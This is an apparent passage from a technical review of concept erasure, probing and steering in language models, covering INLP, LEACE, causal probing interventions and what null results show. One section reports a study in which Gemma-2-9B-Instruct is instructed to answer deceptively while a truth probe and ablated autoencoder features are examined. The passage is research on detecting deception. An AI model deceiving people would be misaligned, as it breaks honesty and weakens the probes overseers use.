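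Adversarial training, which penalises the encoder when a probe can predict the property, did not reliably help either. On MNLI it reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's dependence on negation, and probe accuracy stopped falling at roughly $\kappa$, the accuracy a probe can reach from the task label alone.

### How defenders of erasure can answer

Part of the criticism applies to INLP more than to erasure in general. Running INLP until a classifier collapses shows its worst case. LEACE removes one direction instead of dozens, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a nonlinear method that does not reduce the number of dimensions. These methods limit the damage to other features, but the two-number example shows that they do not separate correlated features.

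It is better to fit LEACE on data in which the shortcut $s$ and the task label $t$ are independent. If only $t$ is encoded, its covariance with $s$ is then zero and LEACE changes nothing. If both are encoded, LEACE removes $s$ and leaves $t$. Kumar and colleagues' own MNLI result at $\kappa = 0.5$ supports this, although balancing removes only the correlations that researchers know about.

When balancing would leave too little data, the eraser can account for the task label instead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* introduces a version of LEACE that removes only the differences in means within each task label. In the example, it would turn $(t, s)$ into $(t, 0)$ and leave a representation containing only $t$ unchanged. The method was developed for privacy in shared medical images, where it recovered most of the task accuracy lost with LEACE. Nobody seems to have applied it to debiased language models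 yet.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead requires the edit to keep the covariance between the representation and the task label. This protects accuracy, but in the example the edit only rescales $t - 0.8s$, so the result still depends on $s$ within each label.

Another option is to change the feature's value instead of erasing it, for instance by moving an overlapping pair's vector to where a non-overlapping pair's would be. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores interventions on completeness (how fully they change the intended property) and selectivity (how little they change others). Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, but methods that changed the value were more complete and more reliable overall than methods that erased it. One plausible reason is that an erased representation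 is unlike anything the later layers received in training.

Elazar and colleagues warned that INLP removes whatever correlates with the label, and that causal interpretations need caution. A successful erasure test therefore supports the claim that the later layers depend on something that covaries with the property in the data used to fit the eraser, which is narrower than the claim that the model uses the property.

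### Evidence from newer models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a dictionary of 16,384. Then they removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer flipped.

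| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe score, counting how strongly they fire | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both probe alignment and effect on the output | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with a probe weight of 1 and a typical activation of 0.01 contributes less than one with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 5.

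The paper's title overstates its results. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe found something that affects behaviour. The study shows, for one model and one layer, that the probe's weights are a poor guide to which components produce the effect. The flips also did not make the model more honest. In one run with the features that were high in both rankings, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

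Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a decodable signal to correct a model's mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes fails medical exam questions that it answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A linear probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tested 29 ways of adding fixed directions to the model's activations, using 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved the model's accuracy, and adding the direction common to all kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 points.

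These directions do affect the model's answers. In the runs that Liu examined in detail, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, mostly for the worse. Projecting out the direction for these failures lowered the score by 3.6 points, while projecting out ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3. Liu calls this edit LEACE, but it is a simpler mean projection. A variant that adjusts for variance lowered the score by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. A small nonlinear network trained to edit the activations raised the score by 2.8 points. The direction seems to overlap with computation that the model needs for correct answers, so any benefit from shifting it comes with harm.

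*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks to control for general damage to the model. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, removing one direction lowered accuracy on text-only navigation puzzles by 27.6 points but did not lower it on logic puzzles. General damage would probably have affected both. In two other models, probes could decode spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but only directions from the image-generation pathway selectively affected spatial tasks.

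### Why a failed intervention does not prove disuse

Each test supports a different claim, and a null result leaves different possibilities open.

| Test | Claim supported if predictions change | Possibility left open if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual input | The model responds to the shortcut, or to something the edit changed with it | It uses the shortcut on other kinds of input |
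| Linear erasure | Later layers depend on something that covaries with the shortcut | They use a nonlinear trace of it |
| Changing the encoded value | Later layers respond to the edited direction | They read the shortcut from another direction |
| Steering towards better answers | The direction can control this behaviour | The model uses it in a way that a fixed shift cannot improve |

Retraining the output layer answers a separate question, whether a new classifier could use the shortcut.

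Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words left visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A model may also hold two copies of a feature and use whichever is stronger, so that erasing either one changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect such duplication in the model Emu3, where removing the direction from early layers hurt almost the same tasks as removing it from late layers.

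The choice of test data can also hide an effect. On ordinary MNLI data, overlap and the correct label usually agree, so a model that loses the shortcut can often reach the same answer from the target feature. Averaging can hide an effect if the shortcut raises the probability of entailment for some pairs and lowers it for others, which could easily happen in a debiased model that has learned to correct for overlap. Measuring the absolute change for each pair avoids this problem.

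A null result is more informative when the same intervention has a clear effect elsewhere. To test word overlap, researchers could fit one eraser for an ordinary BERT and another for a debiased one, using pairs balanced by label. If erasure changes the ordinary model's answers on non-entailed HANS pairs but barely changes the debiased model's probabilities, it is reasonable to conclude that the debiased model does not use overlap on that kind of input. The experiment should also include Kumar and colleagues' check that the edit has no effect on a model whose training gave it no chance to learn the shortcut. Researchers should also report the uncertainty, because a small average change does not rule out a meaningful effect. One of Liu's steering methods changed accuracy by −0.2 points, but its 95% interval ran from −2.8 to +2.4, which is wide enough to include an effect that would matter.
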